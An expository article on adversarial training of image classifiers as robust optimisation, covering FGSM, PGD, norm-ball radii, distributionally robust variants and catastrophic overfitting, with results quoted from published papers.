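# Adversarial training as robust optimisation, and how to choose the perturbation radius

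## Adversarial examples and the first adversarial training

Adversarial training is a way of fitting machine-learning models, mainly neural networks, in which the training procedure slightly alters each input before the model learns from it. The procedure chooses the alteration, within a small neighbourhood of the input, to make the model's current error as large as possible. Researchers devised the method in 2013 and 2014, after finding that networks that classify images well misclassified the same images after changes too small to see. In *Understanding Adversarial Training* (2015), Shaham, Yamada and Negahban then interpreted the method as a case of robust optimisation, the branch of mathematics that seeks the solution with the best worst-case result when the data may lie anywhere in a stated set. Under this interpretation, the neighbourhood's radius ε defines what an attacker may do,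 and somebody has to choose its value. A later variant, virtual adversarial training, needs no labels, so it can be used in semi-supervised learning, where most examples are unlabelled.

### Classifiers, parameters and settings

A classifier is a function that maps an input, such as the pixel values of an image, to one of a fixed number of classes. Serban, Poll and Visser (2018), in *Adversarial Examples*, write it as $\hat{y} = f(\theta, x)$, where x is the input, ŷ the predicted class and θ the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The error rate, the share of inputs that the model gets wrong, changes in jumps as the parameters change, so it cannot be used to work out which way to adjust them. Training instead uses a smoother quantity, the loss $J(\theta, x, y)$, which gets smaller as the model gives a higher probability to the true label y.

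Training computes the gradient of the loss with respect to θ (the rate at which the loss changes as each parameter changes), moves the parameters slightly in the opposite direction, and repeats this over the training examples. Backpropagation, the algorithm that computes the gradient, applies the chain rule backwards through the layers of the network. It can continue back to the input and compute the gradient $\nabla_x J$, which gives the direction and rate at which a small change to each pixel raises the loss. The attacks described below depend on this second gradient, which ordinary training does not use.

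Hyperparameters are settings that training does not learn, such as the number of layers, the length of training and the penalty on large weights. A low training loss is a poor guide to choosing them, because it favours settings that let the model memorise its examples. *Best practices*, a set of Stanford teaching notes, describes the usual routine of splitting the data into training, validation and test sets, adjusting the hyperparameters while watching the validation error, and keeping the test set for the final figure. The radius used in adversarial training is also a hyperparameter, but it is awkward to choose this way because the validation error can be measured on either the original inputs or inputs altered by an attacker.

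### The discovery

Attacks on classifiers are older than deep learning. NIST (2025), the American standards institute, dates early instances to 1988 and to 2004, when two groups fooled the linear classifiers in spam filters. Serban and colleagues point out that attackers in that early work might rewrite a whole e-mail, whereas later attackers look for the smallest change that works. In 2013 two groups independently found such changes by gradient-based search. One group, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), coined the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. In a typical case from MIT lecture notes, a network classifies a photograph of a pig as an airliner after noise too faint to notice is added.

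Szegedy and colleagues posed the search as an optimisation problem. Given an image x with pixel values between 0 and 1 and a wrong label l, they sought the perturbation r of least Euclidean length that would make the network classify x + r as l while keeping every pixel in range. The exact problem is hard, so they used L-BFGS, a general-purpose numerical optimiser, to minimise a weighted sum of the size of r and the loss on the label l, and searched over the weight. The search succeeded for every network they studied and every image they tried.

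On MNIST, a set of 784-pixel images of handwritten digits, a typical adversarial change of about 0.06 per pixel (root mean square) reduced a small network's accuracy to zero. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1, about sixteen times as large, made the digits hardly readable, but half were still classified correctly. The adversarial changes also partly transferred between networks. Images built to fool one network caused an error rate of 5.9% in a second network trained on a separate set of images, and 43% when the researchers amplified the change to 0.1 per pixel. Random noise of that larger size caused an error rate of 2.7%.

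### Why small changes add up

Szegedy and colleagues guessed that adversarial examples sit in rare pockets spread densely through the input space, a little like the rational numbers among the reals. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) found this hard to reconcile with the fact that adversarial examples made for one network can also fool others. They proposed a simpler explanation that already applies to a linear model.

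A linear model scores an input x by the weighted sum w·x, so a perturbation η changes the score by w·η. If no coordinate may change by more than ε, the score increases most when each coordinate moves by ε in the direction of its weight's sign. The increase is then ε times the sum of the absolute weights, which is εmn for n weights of average magnitude m. With ε and m fixed, the increase grows in proportion to n.

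An image in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs, has 3,072 values. Suppose that every weight is +0.01 or −0.01, and that each value may move by 8/255, which is eight brightness steps in an ordinary 8-bit image. Changing one value then shifts the score by about 0.0003. Changing all 3,072 in the directions that lower the score shifts it by 0.01 × (8/255) × 3,072 ≈ 0.96. In a logistic classifier, which turns a score s into the probability $1/(1+e^{-s})$, this could lower a score of 0.5 (a probability of 62%) to −0.46 (39%) and reverse the decision. If the signs are random, as in noise, most of the contributions cancel and the typical shift is about 0.017, smaller by a factor of √3,072 ≈ 55.

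The shift grows in proportion to n if the weights keep their size as n increases. If the Euclidean length of w stays constant instead, the weights shrink as 1/√n and the shift grows only as √n.

### The fast gradient sign method

A deep network is not linear in its input, but over a short enough distance its loss nearly is. Write g for the gradient $\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)$. The first-order expansion of the loss around x, which Shaham and colleagues use for the derivation, is

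$$J(\theta, x+\eta, y) \approx J(\theta, x, y) + \sum_i g_i\,\eta_i .$$

The first term does not depend on η. Each product in the sum is at most $\epsilon|g_i|$ and reaches that value when $\eta_i = \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(g_i)$. Because the limit applies to every coordinate separately, all of them can reach their maximum at once, and the best perturbation is

$$\eta = \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\big).$$

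This is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). It needs one gradient per image, whereas the earlier search needed an optimisation run for each.

The result is exact for logistic regression. Goodfellow and colleagues attacked a logistic regression model that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s with a 1.6% error rate, and perturbations with ε = 0.25 raised that rate to 99%. With the same ε, a deeper maxout network (each of whose units outputs the largest of several linear functions) misclassified 89.4% of the digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

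The derivation explains the behaviour of real networks only if they are linear enough. Many are piecewise linear, so *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this by counting the linear pieces along the line from an image to its FGSM version. The line crossed many pieces, which lay more densely there than along random directions, and the paper treats this as falsifying the linearity assumption. The assumption does fail in its strict form, but the explanation built on it may still hold in a looser form, since a function can cross many pieces whose slopes hardly differ, and Goodfellow and colleagues had themselves described the network's scores along this line as piecewise linear. For a deep network, FGSM is clearly not guaranteed to find the worst input in the neighbourhood of an image. It finds a bad one with little computation, but projected gradient descent (PGD),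 a later attack that takes many small steps, often finds a worse one.

### Norm balls and the units of the radius

Limiting the change in each coordinate to at most ε is one of several ways to define a small perturbation. Each way corresponds to a norm, a measure of length, and the inputs within distance ε of x form a norm ball around x. For the three norms that matter here, the table lists the perturbation that raises the linearised loss most, and the length of a change of 8/255 in each of the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image whose pixel values range from 0 to 1.

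| Norm | Length of a perturbation | Most damaging choice under the linear approximation | Length of the 8/255 change |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | Sum of the absolute changes | The whole allowance on the value with the largest gradient | 96.4 |
| ℓ2 | Square root of the sum of squared changes | A step along the gradient | 1.74 |
| ℓ∞ | Largest single change | Every value by ε, as in FGSM | 0.031 |

The largest ℓ2 length of any perturbation in the ℓ∞ ball of radius 8/255 is (8/255) × √3,072 ≈ 1.74, reached when every value changes by the full 8/255. Radii in different norms therefore cannot be compared directly. An ℓ2 perturbation of length 8/255, spread evenly over the image, changes each value by only about a seventh of one brightness step. The ℓ2 ball of radius 1.74 contains the whole ℓ∞ ball, but it also contains images in which three values have changed from 0 to 1, a perturbation of length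 √3 ≈ 1.73. Such concentrated changes can make a network misclassify an image. Shaham and colleagues, working with the ℓ1 norm, made a network misread digits by changing one pixel.

Even within one norm, the size of a perturbation depends on the scale of the pixels. Goodfellow and colleagues used an ε of 0.25 on MNIST, with pixels between 0 and 1, and an ε of 0.1 on CIFAR-10, with images preprocessed to have a standard deviation of roughly 0.5. Their ε of 0.007 on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, is the smallest brightness step after the network's own conversion of the image. On a scale from 0 to 1, that step would be 1/255, or about 0.004. Szegedy and colleagues reported root-mean-square changes per pixel. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so multiplying these values by √784 = 28 gives ℓ2 lengths. Their average minimum distortions on MNIST, from 0.058 to 0.14 depending on the model,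 are ℓ2 lengths of about 1.6 to 3.9. An ℓ∞ radius of 0.25 on the same images allows ℓ2 lengths up to 7.

### Training on the examples

Szegedy and colleagues had already tried training on adversarial examples. They kept a pool of these examples, continually replaced part of it with new ones, and mixed the pool into the MNIST training set. A small network trained this way had a test error below 1.2%, compared with 1.6% for networks of that size trained with only a penalty on large weights and around 1.3% for those trained with dropout, which switches off random units during training. The gain appeared only when the researchers also perturbed the outputs of the hidden layers, and L-BFGS required so much computation that the experiments stayed small.

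FGSM removed most of that cost. Goodfellow and colleagues trained on an even mixture of the ordinary loss and the loss at the perturbed input,

$$\tilde J(\theta, x, y) = \tfrac12\, J(\theta, x, y) + \tfrac12\, J\big(\theta,\; x + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)),\; y\big),$$

and generated the perturbations anew as the parameters changed, so that the examples always targeted the current model. The equal weights were a first guess, which worked well enough that they tried no others. They described the procedure as minimising the worst-case error under an adversary's perturbations, which is the min-max problem of robust optimisation in words.

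With adversarial training, the error of a maxout network with dropout on ordinary MNIST digits fell from 0.94% to 0.84%. That is a difference of ten images in a test set of 10,000, which could be due to chance. A larger network gives better evidence, with an error of 1.14% without adversarial training and an average of 0.782% over five runs with it, although those runs also used a different rule for when to stop. The effect on attacked digits was much larger, with the error under FGSM falling from 89.4% to 17.9%. When the adversarially trained model misclassified an attacked digit, its average confidence in the wrong answer was still 81.4%.

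Two control runs show that the reduction in error came from the choice of direction. Goodfellow and colleagues trained the same kind of network with random noise. In one run they added or subtracted ε at random at each pixel, and in the other they drew each change uniformly between −ε and ε. The errors under FGSM were 86.2% and 90.4%, about the same as with no defence, as one would expect if random changes mostly cancel. The 17.9% error was measured with the same one-step attack that produced the training examples, so it is little evidence of how the network would fare against a stronger attack.

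### Two aims

These experiments had two goals. The first was to predict better on ordinary data, measured by clean accuracy, which is the accuracy on unaltered test inputs. The second was to resist attack, measured by robust accuracy, which is the accuracy on test inputs that an attacker has perturbed within a stated ball. A robust accuracy means little without the norm, radius and attack used to measure it. The radius of the test attack can differ from the radius used in training.

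In early work, adversarial training seemed to improve both clean accuracy and robustness. Shaham and colleagues trained networks on one-step perturbations and compared them with ordinarily trained baselines. With the ℓ∞ ball, clean accuracy rose from 99.09% to 99.33% on MNIST and from 90.79% to 91.36% on CIFAR-10. The same networks correctly classified 80% and 65% of two collections of adversarial examples on which the baselines scored zero. Those examples had been built against the baselines, however, and an attacker facing the new networks would compute new perturbations. When the researchers did this with FGSM, the new networks still outperformed the baselines, though this tested only a one-step attack.

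NIST still lists adversarial training among the most promising defences, but notes that it usually reduces accuracy on clean data. This complicates choosing ε on a validation set, because the value that gives the lowest clean error can differ from the one that gives the lowest adversarial error. Goodfellow and colleagues met a mild form of this problem when deciding how long to train their larger network. The clean validation error had almost levelled off while the adversarial validation error was still changing, so they used the adversarial error to decide when to stop, then reported the clean test error as their main result.

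## The min-max problem over input neighbourhoods

Robust optimisation developed in operations research, the mathematics of planning and allocating resources. The uncertain quantities there are prices, demands and measurements, and there is usually no attacker. The worst-case objective in adversarial training comes from this field, as does some of the algebra for finding the worst case.

### A robust linear programme

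A linear programme minimises a linear cost subject to linear constraints. Its coefficients are usually treated as exact, though they often come from measurements or forecasts. Ben-Tal, El Ghaoui and Nemirovski illustrate the risk of this with a small example in *Robust Optimization*. A drug company with a budget of $100,000 can extract an active agent from two raw materials. The first costs $100 per kilogram and contains 0.01 g of the agent per kilogram. The second costs $199.90 per kilogram and contains 0.02 g, so a gram of agent from it is slightly cheaper ($9,995 against $10,000). If these figures are exact, the best plan is to buy only the second material, for a profit of $8,820.

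Suppose the agent content may differ from its listed value by 0.5% in the first material and by 2% in the second. If the second material's content is 2% below the listed value, the company can make 2% less of the drug, and its profit drops to about $6,900, more than a fifth below the profit originally planned. A robust plan must remain feasible for every content in these ranges. At the lowest content in each range, a gram of agent costs about $10,050 from the first material and $10,199 from the second. Under the robust plan, the company therefore buys only the first material and is guaranteed a profit of $8,295, about 6% less than originally planned.

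The set of values that the uncertain data may take is the uncertainty set. Ben-Tal and colleagues define the robust counterpart of a problem as the search for the decision with the best worst-case value, among the decisions that satisfy the constraints for all data in the set. They derive this definition from three assumptions about the decision maker, who

- must decide before the true data are known,
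- answers for the outcome only if the data lie in the set, and
- cannot tolerate any violation of a constraint while they do.

The first two carry over to classifiers, since training fixes the parameters before an attacker chooses an input, and training for a given ball gives no guarantee about inputs outside it. The ban on violations does not carry over, because adversarial training minimises the worst-case loss without setting an upper limit on it. Even the best solution may therefore misclassify many attacked inputs.

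A constraint that must hold for every point of a set looks like infinitely many constraints. Bertsimas, Brown and Caramanis (2010), in *Theory and applications of Robust Optimization*, survey the ways to reduce them to one. Write v for the decision and a for the uncertain coefficients. Then a·v ≤ b holds for every a in the set exactly when the largest value of a·v over the set is at most b. If the set is a norm ball of radius ε around a nominal value ā, that largest value is

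$$\max_{\|a-\bar a\|\le\epsilon} a\cdot v \;=\; \bar a\cdot v + \epsilon\,\|v\|_* ,$$

where ‖v‖\* is the dual norm of v, the largest change in a·v that a perturbation of norm one can cause. For the ℓ∞ ball, the dual norm is the sum of the absolute entries, which gives the same ε-times-absolute-weights term as FGSM on a linear classifier.

With the ℓ1 or ℓ∞ ball, the robust version of a linear programme is also a linear programme, and with the ℓ2 ball it is a slightly harder type of problem that standard solvers also handle efficiently. But Bertsimas and colleagues note that the robust counterpart of an arbitrary convex problem is intractable in general, and training a neural network is not even a convex problem.

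### The training problem and its algorithm

In the training problem of Shaham and colleagues, the uncertain data are the inputs. Each training input $x_i$ has its own uncertainty set $\mathcal{U}_i$, a small neighbourhood of $x_i$, and the problem is

$$\min_\theta \big[L_1(\theta) + \dots + L_m(\theta)\big], \qquad \text{where} \quad L_i(\theta) = \max_{x' \in\, \mathcal{U}_i} J(\theta, x', y_i).$$

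The inner maximisation searches for the input in $\mathcal{U}_i$ with the highest loss under the current network, and the outer minimisation searches for parameters that make these highest losses small. Each example has its own maximum because the adversary may alter each input independently. The label $y_i$ stays fixed, which makes sense only if every input in the set belongs to the same class as $x_i$. Matyasko and Chau (2018), in *Improved Network Robustness with Adversary Critic*, call this the most important condition on an uncertainty set, and add that a poorly chosen set can make the model overly conservative.

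An invented example shows how the inner maximum can change which model is best. Suppose each input has two features. The first is +1 or −1, and its sign agrees with the label in 95% of cases. The second is +0.1 or −0.1, and its sign always agrees. A classifier that uses only the second feature makes no errors on unaltered inputs. But an adversary who can change each feature by up to 0.2 can always reverse the second feature's sign, so this classifier gets every input wrong. A classifier that uses only the first feature keeps its 5% error rate, because a change of 0.2 cannot reverse the sign of a value of ±1. Like the robust production plan, the robust classifier does slightly worse on the nominal data but avoids a large loss in the worst case.

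For a neural network, the exact inner maximum is intractable in general, and a long search for it at every update would take too much time. Shaham and colleagues therefore reduce each of the two problems to a single step. For each mini-batch (a small group of training examples), their algorithm does the following:

1. It holds the parameters fixed and computes the gradient of the loss with respect to each input.
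2. It replaces each input by the point of $\mathcal{U}_i$ that maximises the first-order approximation of the loss.
3. It computes the gradient with respect to the parameters at these new inputs and takes one descent step.

For the next mini-batch, new perturbations are computed using the updated network. Every parameter update uses perturbed inputs, and the original inputs serve only as starting points. Each update needs two forward and backward passes instead of one, so Shaham and colleagues expected training to take about twice as long. On CIFAR-10, networks trained this way converged in about as many epochs as an ordinary network.

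### How the choice of set gives known methods

For a norm ball, step 2 has a closed-form solution, and the approximate loss rises by ε times the dual norm of the input gradient g. A two-pixel image might, for example, have g = (3, −4), with ε = 0.1.

| Ball | Perturbation | Rise in the approximate loss | Resulting method |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | (0.1, −0.1) | 0.7 | Training on FGSM examples |
| ℓ2 | (0.06, −0.08) | 0.5 | Training on steps along the gradient |
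| ℓ1 | (0, −0.1) | 0.4 | Training on changes to one or a few pixels |

Shaham and colleagues also consider a set that is not a full ball. Suppose that natural images lie on a smooth surface of low dimension, a manifold, inside the much larger space of all possible pixel values. The uncertainty set is then the part of an ℓ2 ball that lies on this surface. Over a short distance the surface is nearly flat, so the best perturbation is the gradient projected onto the tangent plane at x and scaled to length ε. To first order, the worst-case loss becomes

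$$J(\theta,x,y) + \epsilon\,\|\Pi_x\, g\|_2 ,$$

where $\Pi_x$ is the projection onto the tangent plane. The second term penalises a loss that changes quickly as x moves along the surface.

The manifold tangent classifier, a method from 2011, has a similar penalty. It estimates the tangent directions with an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress and reconstruct its inputs, and then penalises the squared slopes of the classifier's output in those directions. This differs from penalising the slope of the loss, and Shaham and colleagues claim only an analogy. A set of this kind probably suits prediction on ordinary data better than defence. If the noise-like changes that fool networks lead off the surface, the set leaves them out.

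### The experiments of Shaham and colleagues

The baseline was a small convolutional network on MNIST and a variant of the larger VGG network on CIFAR-10. Shaham and colleagues perturbed test images that the baselines classified correctly, using one step in each of the three norms, and kept the perturbed images that the baselines misclassified. This gave 1,203 adversarial examples for MNIST and 1,712 for CIFAR-10. They then trained the same networks with their algorithm, once for each norm.

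| Training | MNIST, clean accuracy | MNIST, stored examples | CIFAR-10, clean accuracy | CIFAR-10, stored examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.09% | 0% | 90.79% | 0% |
| ℓ1 ball | 99.16% | 33.83% | 91.11% | 56.31% |
| ℓ2 ball | 99.28% | 76.55% | 91.04% | 59.92% |
| ℓ∞ ball | 99.33% | 79.96% | 91.36% | 65.01% |

All six adversarially trained networks had higher clean accuracy than their baselines. The largest gains were 24 images in 10,000 on MNIST and 57 in 10,000 on CIFAR-10. The three comparisons on each data set share one baseline, so one unlucky baseline run could explain much of the pattern. The ℓ∞ ball gave the best result in every column, but Shaham and colleagues do not state the radii they trained with. Since radii in different norms are not comparable, the ranking may reflect the sizes of the balls as much as their shapes.

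The columns for stored examples are weak evidence of robustness, since perturbations that follow the baselines' gradients may be harmless to a network with different gradients. The FGSM attacks that Shaham and colleagues computed afresh for each network are a fairer test but still a weak one, because FGSM tries only one point of the ball. If the loss rises along the direction of the gradient's sign, peaks halfway to the edge of the ball and then falls, FGSM jumps to the edge and misses the peak. Training on FGSM examples can even encourage this shape, since only the loss at the edge enters the objective. The ball may still contain an adversarial example that an attack failed to find, so accuracy under any particular attack is an upper bound on accuracy against the worst input in the ball. With a one-step attack, the bound can be very loose.

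### The population version

The problem of Shaham and colleagues concerns the training examples, while a defender cares about inputs that the model has not met. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, state the problem for the distribution $\mathcal{D}$ from which all examples come:

$$\min_\theta \rho(\theta), \qquad \rho(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} J(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big].$$

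Here $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of allowed perturbations, which in their experiments is the ℓ∞ ball of radius ε. They trace this type of formulation to the statistician Abraham Wald.

The formula is nearly the same as before, but Mądry and colleagues use it differently. They start with an attack model, which specifies exactly what the adversary may do, and use $\mathcal{S}$ to express it. Many earlier defences responded to particular attacks without specifying a class of attacks that they would stop. In this framework, an attack is an algorithm for the inner maximisation and a defence is an algorithm for the outer minimisation. FGSM and PGD both try to solve the inner problem, FGSM in one step and PGD in many.

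They also point out that if the loss is small at every allowed perturbation of an input, no allowed attack on that input can succeed, whatever algorithm the attacker uses. Cross-entropy, the usual classification loss, is −ln q, where q is the probability that the model gives to the true label. When the model picks another label, q is at most 1/2, so the loss is at least ln 2 ≈ 0.69. The share of inputs on which some allowed perturbation causes an error is therefore at most ρ(θ)/ln 2. For example, an average worst-case loss ρ(θ) of 0.07 would limit that share to about 10%.

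Nobody can compute ρ(θ) directly, because the expectation is over the whole distribution and the defender has only a sample. The maximum is also hard to compute. An attack finds one bad point in the ball, which gives a lower bound on the maximum, but the guarantee requires an upper bound. The definition of ρ(θ) does not depend on how close attacks such as PGD come to the true maximum.

### Random noise and the mixed loss

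Adding random noise to the training inputs also exposes a model to a neighbourhood of each input, but it minimises the average loss there rather than the maximum. For a random perturbation η with mean zero, the average of g·η is zero, so to first order the noise does not change the average loss. It has an effect only through curvature, the second-order term. The worst perturbation raises the first-order loss by ε times the dual norm of g, so min-max training acts directly on the slope. This fits the control runs of Goodfellow and colleagues, in which networks trained on random noise were about as vulnerable to FGSM as undefended networks.

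The average and worst cases can be closer together when a problem has few uncertain quantities. Ben-Tal and colleagues examine a linear programme in which the coefficients of one constraint may be wrong by 0.1%. The worst combination of errors violates the constraint by about 450% of its right-hand side. Random errors violate it half of the time, and by more than 150% in 18% of samples, so the worst case is only a few times as bad as violations that random errors produce fairly often. At the computed solution, only seven uncertain terms in the constraint are non-zero, and one of them supplies about half of the total, which leaves little room for errors to cancel. An image classifier adds up thousands of small terms, so the gap between the average and worst cases is much wider.

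The even mixture of clean and FGSM loss that Goodfellow and colleagues used is closer to the min-max problem. Shaham and colleagues, who train only on perturbed inputs, call it a variant of their own framework, which is fair, but the same radius means different things in the two methods. To first order, the loss at the FGSM example is J + ε‖g‖₁. The mixture is therefore

$$\tfrac12 J + \tfrac12\big(J + \epsilon\|g\|_1\big) = J + \tfrac{\epsilon}{2}\|g\|_1 ,$$

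which is the worst-case loss at radius ε/2. As far as the linear approximation holds, the ε of 0.25 in the MNIST experiments of Goodfellow and colleagues corresponds to a pure min-max radius of 0.125. Authors use the name "adversarial training" for both versions. Matyasko and Chau, for example, define it as a weighted sum of clean and perturbed losses, while Mądry and colleagues replace every training example.

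### When the adversary moves the whole distribution

In distributionally robust optimisation, the adversary changes the probability distribution P of the data into another distribution Q that is close to it, and the model minimises the expected loss under the worst Q. The usual measure of closeness in work on adversarial examples is the Wasserstein distance, which treats a distribution as a mass spread over the input space and measures how far the mass must move. For a distance d between inputs and a number p ≥ 1, it is

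$$W_p(P,Q) = \Big(\inf_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,x')\sim\pi}\big[d(x,x')^p\big]\Big)^{1/p},$$

where π ranges over all plans for moving the mass of P so that it forms Q. If the adversary may not alter labels, moving mass between labels has infinite cost.

Staib and Jegelka, in *Distributionally Robust Deep Learning as a Generalization of Adversarial Training*, describe what this adversary does to a finite training set. Apart from a small technical error, it moves all the examples together, each $x_i$ to a new point $\tilde x_i$, subject to a shared budget:

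$$\Big(\tfrac1n \sum_{i=1}^n d(\tilde x_i, x_i)^p\Big)^{1/p} \le \epsilon .$$

With 100 images, p = 2 and ε = 0.1, the adversary could move every image by 0.1, 25 images by 0.2, or a single image by 1. It will move the images where doing so raises the loss most, and leave the images that are hard to attack unchanged.

Staib and Jegelka prove that, for the same ε, the distributional adversary is at least as strong as the pointwise one, which may move each input by up to ε. If every input moves to the worst point of its own ball, no move is longer than ε, so the average stays within the budget. The distributional adversary can therefore always use the pointwise attack. The two adversaries coincide when p = ∞, because the distance limits the longest move instead of an average. No input may then leave its ball, and the problem is exactly the min-max problem over norm balls.

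The distributional version can give a generalisation guarantee. If the true distribution lies within distance ε₁ of the training sample, then a model with a low worst-case loss on the sample at budget ε₁ + ε₂ also has a low worst-case loss on the true distribution against perturbations of size ε₂. Here ε₁ allows for sampling error and ε₂ for the attacker. In thousands of dimensions, however, the Wasserstein distance between a sample and its distribution shrinks very slowly as the sample grows, so ε₁ may be far larger than any perturbation we would call small.

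Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, replace the budget with a price. Their adversary may move an input as far as it likes but pays for the distance, so that the loss for one example becomes, with the squared ℓ2 distance,

$$\max_{x'} \big\{ J(\theta,x',y) - \gamma\,\|x'-x\|_2^2 \big\}.$$

To first order, the optimal perturbation is g/(2γ), so inputs with steeper gradients move further, whereas in an ℓ2 ball every input moves by ε. A larger penalty γ corresponds to a smaller budget.

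The penalty can make the inner maximisation easier to solve. If the loss is smooth in the input and γ is large compared with its curvature, the expression in braces has a single maximum that gradient ascent reaches quickly, and Sinha and colleagues prove that training converges. But a large γ means small perturbations, and the smoothness condition excludes networks with ReLU units, a common type of unit that outputs zero for negative inputs and has a kink at zero. Sinha and colleagues show that finding the worst perturbation for these networks is NP-hard, meaning that no efficient general algorithm is likely to exist.

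In Staib and Jegelka's MNIST experiments, training against a distributional adversary, which is stronger in theory, did not produce a more robust network than training against a pointwise one. They attacked every network with multi-step FGSM, and the one trained on pointwise multi-step perturbations had the lowest error. One-step FGSM training did about as well as their best distributional method. They suggest that their algorithm may not have found the worst distribution, or that a model trained against the stronger adversary accepts a higher loss under pointwise attack. The test attack was also pointwise, which suits networks trained against pointwise attacks. When they raised p from 2 to 7, the distances by which the adversary moved individual images clustered around the overall ε of 0.1, and the results approached those of FGSM training, consistent with the equality at p = ∞.

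## Does adversarial training solve the min-max problem?

The min-max problem defines the best possible parameters, but training algorithms only approximate each part of it. Training on attacked inputs gives a classifier with a low worst-case error on new data if four premises hold:

1. The attack finds an input whose loss is close to the maximum in the ball.
2. A parameter step that reduces the loss at this input also reduces the maximum.
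3. A low worst-case cross-entropy means a low worst-case error rate.
4. A low worst-case loss on the training examples carries over to new examples.

For neural networks, each premise holds only with qualifications, and the premise about the attack becomes less safe as ε grows.

### How close PGD comes to the maximum

Instead of the single step of FGSM, projected gradient descent (PGD) takes several smaller ones and computes a new gradient after each. It usually starts at a random point of the ball around x and repeats

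$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(\theta, x^t, y))\big),$$

where α is the step size and Π is the projection onto the ball. For the ℓ∞ ball, the projection takes any pixel value that has moved more than ε from its original value and puts it back at the nearest allowed value. On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues trained with seven steps of 2/255 in a ball of radius 8/255. Each parameter update then needs eight forward and backward passes, compared with two for FGSM training.

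To see how good the resulting maxima are, they restarted PGD from 100,000 random points in the ball around each of a few MNIST and CIFAR-10 images. For both ordinary and adversarially trained networks, the final losses for each image lay in a narrow range without outliers. The end points were about as far apart as random points in the ball. Many different perturbations therefore raise the loss by about the same amount, and a run of PGD finds one of them.

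Random restarts cannot rule out an isolated maximum with a much higher loss, as Mądry and colleagues acknowledge. If none of 100,000 random starts leads to such a maximum, we can say with 95% confidence that the region from which PGD would climb to it fills less than 0.003% of the ball. This is a weak limit in high dimensions, where a region can be nearly as wide as the ball in every coordinate and still almost never contain a random start. For example, a box 99% as wide as the ball in each of the 3,072 coordinates of a CIFAR-10 image fills only 0.99^3072 ≈ 4 × 10⁻¹⁴ of the ball's volume.

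Mądry and colleagues reply that an attacker who uses gradients would probably miss such a maximum too. They conjecture that no attack based only on gradients will do much better than PGD, and compare this with cryptography, where security means that no adversary with realistic computing power can succeed. Resistance to gradient-based attacks is a reasonable practical standard, but it is weaker than the min-max guarantee, which covers every perturbation in the ball. Mądry and colleagues also concede that researchers do not yet understand the computational difficulty of many such problems in machine learning.

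A single short run of PGD also misses some adversarial examples that longer or repeated runs find. Their CIFAR-10 network had a robust accuracy of 50.0% under the seven-step attack used in training and 45.8% under a 20-step attack. On MNIST, with ε = 0.3, accuracy fell from 93.2% under one run of 40 steps to 89.3% under 20 runs of 100 steps. A gradient attack with a different loss function left the CIFAR-10 network with an accuracy of 46.8%. This was no better than 20-step PGD, which supports the conjecture.

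### Catastrophic overfitting

The search for the maximum can fail completely when FGSM is the training attack. Mądry and colleagues trained the same CIFAR-10 network in three ways and attacked each version at a radius of 8/255.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under FGSM | Accuracy under 20-step PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2% | 32.7% | 3.5% |
| On FGSM examples | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% |
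| On PGD examples | 87.3% | 56.1% | 45.8% |

The network trained on FGSM examples classified FGSM-attacked images more accurately than clean ones, but PGD fooled it on every image. Researchers call this failure catastrophic overfitting. Mądry and colleagues say that FGSM is a reasonable training attack at smaller radii, where the loss is often close enough to linear for FGSM and PGD to find similar examples.

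Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026), in *SORA*, attacked a collapsed CIFAR-10 network with FGSM perturbations of several sizes to see how the loss changes along the direction of the FGSM step. The network's accuracy was 38% at 3/255, 91% at 5/255, 58% at 9/255 and 41% at 17/255. Under PGD, it was below 0.2% at all four radii. The FGSM perturbation of 3/255 did more damage than the one of 5/255 because the loss has a bump between the clean image and the point where the training attack lands, and FGSM steps over it.

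The collapse often takes less than one epoch (a pass through the training set) and can happen without reducing clean accuracy, so a developer who watches only that may miss it. Teymourian and colleagues detect it by comparing the input gradients before and after the attack step, which point in nearly the same direction if the loss is nearly linear but not if it bends sharply. In one run, this similarity began to fall about 50 parameter updates before the accuracies under FGSM and PGD visibly diverged.

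Larger radii make the collapse more likely, because the loss must stay nearly linear over a longer single step. Teymourian and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks with four one-step methods designed to prevent the collapse. The table gives the networks' accuracy under ten-step PGD.

| Method | ε = 4/255 | ε = 8/255 | ε = 12/255 | ε = 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATAS | 61.53% | 41.91% | 12.08% | 8.86% |
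| MultiGrad | 66.49% | 43.33% | 36.65% | 0.00% |
| N-FGSM | 66.44% | 48.73% | 37.54% | 29.23% |
| SORA | 66.86% | 48.64% | 37.32% | 27.12% |

ATAS adapts the step size to the size of the gradient. N-FGSM adds strong random noise to the image before the step and does not project the result back into the ball. The results are consistent with a test radius equal to the training radius, so part of each decline comes from the stronger test attack. This probably accounts for the fall in N-FGSM's robust accuracy from 48.73% at 8/255 to 37.54% at 12/255, but it cannot account for ATAS's fall from 41.91% to 12.08%. The 12.08% figure has a standard deviation of 9.6 points, so some runs probably collapsed further than others. ATAS's clean accuracy fell only from 87.3% to 86.9%.

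SORA, the method that Teymourian and colleagues propose, estimates how far the loss keeps rising. Suppose the loss has slope $s_0$ along the attack direction at the start and slope $s_1$ after a trial step of length α. If the slope changes at a constant rate, it reaches zero, and the loss its peak, at a distance of

$$\frac{\alpha}{1 - s_1/s_0}.$$

When the slope has halved, for example, the peak is at twice the trial step. SORA uses a version of this formula with a fixed numerator and an upper limit. It takes the slopes from earlier batches, so it needs no extra gradients. It then draws the step for each pixel value at random between zero and the estimate.

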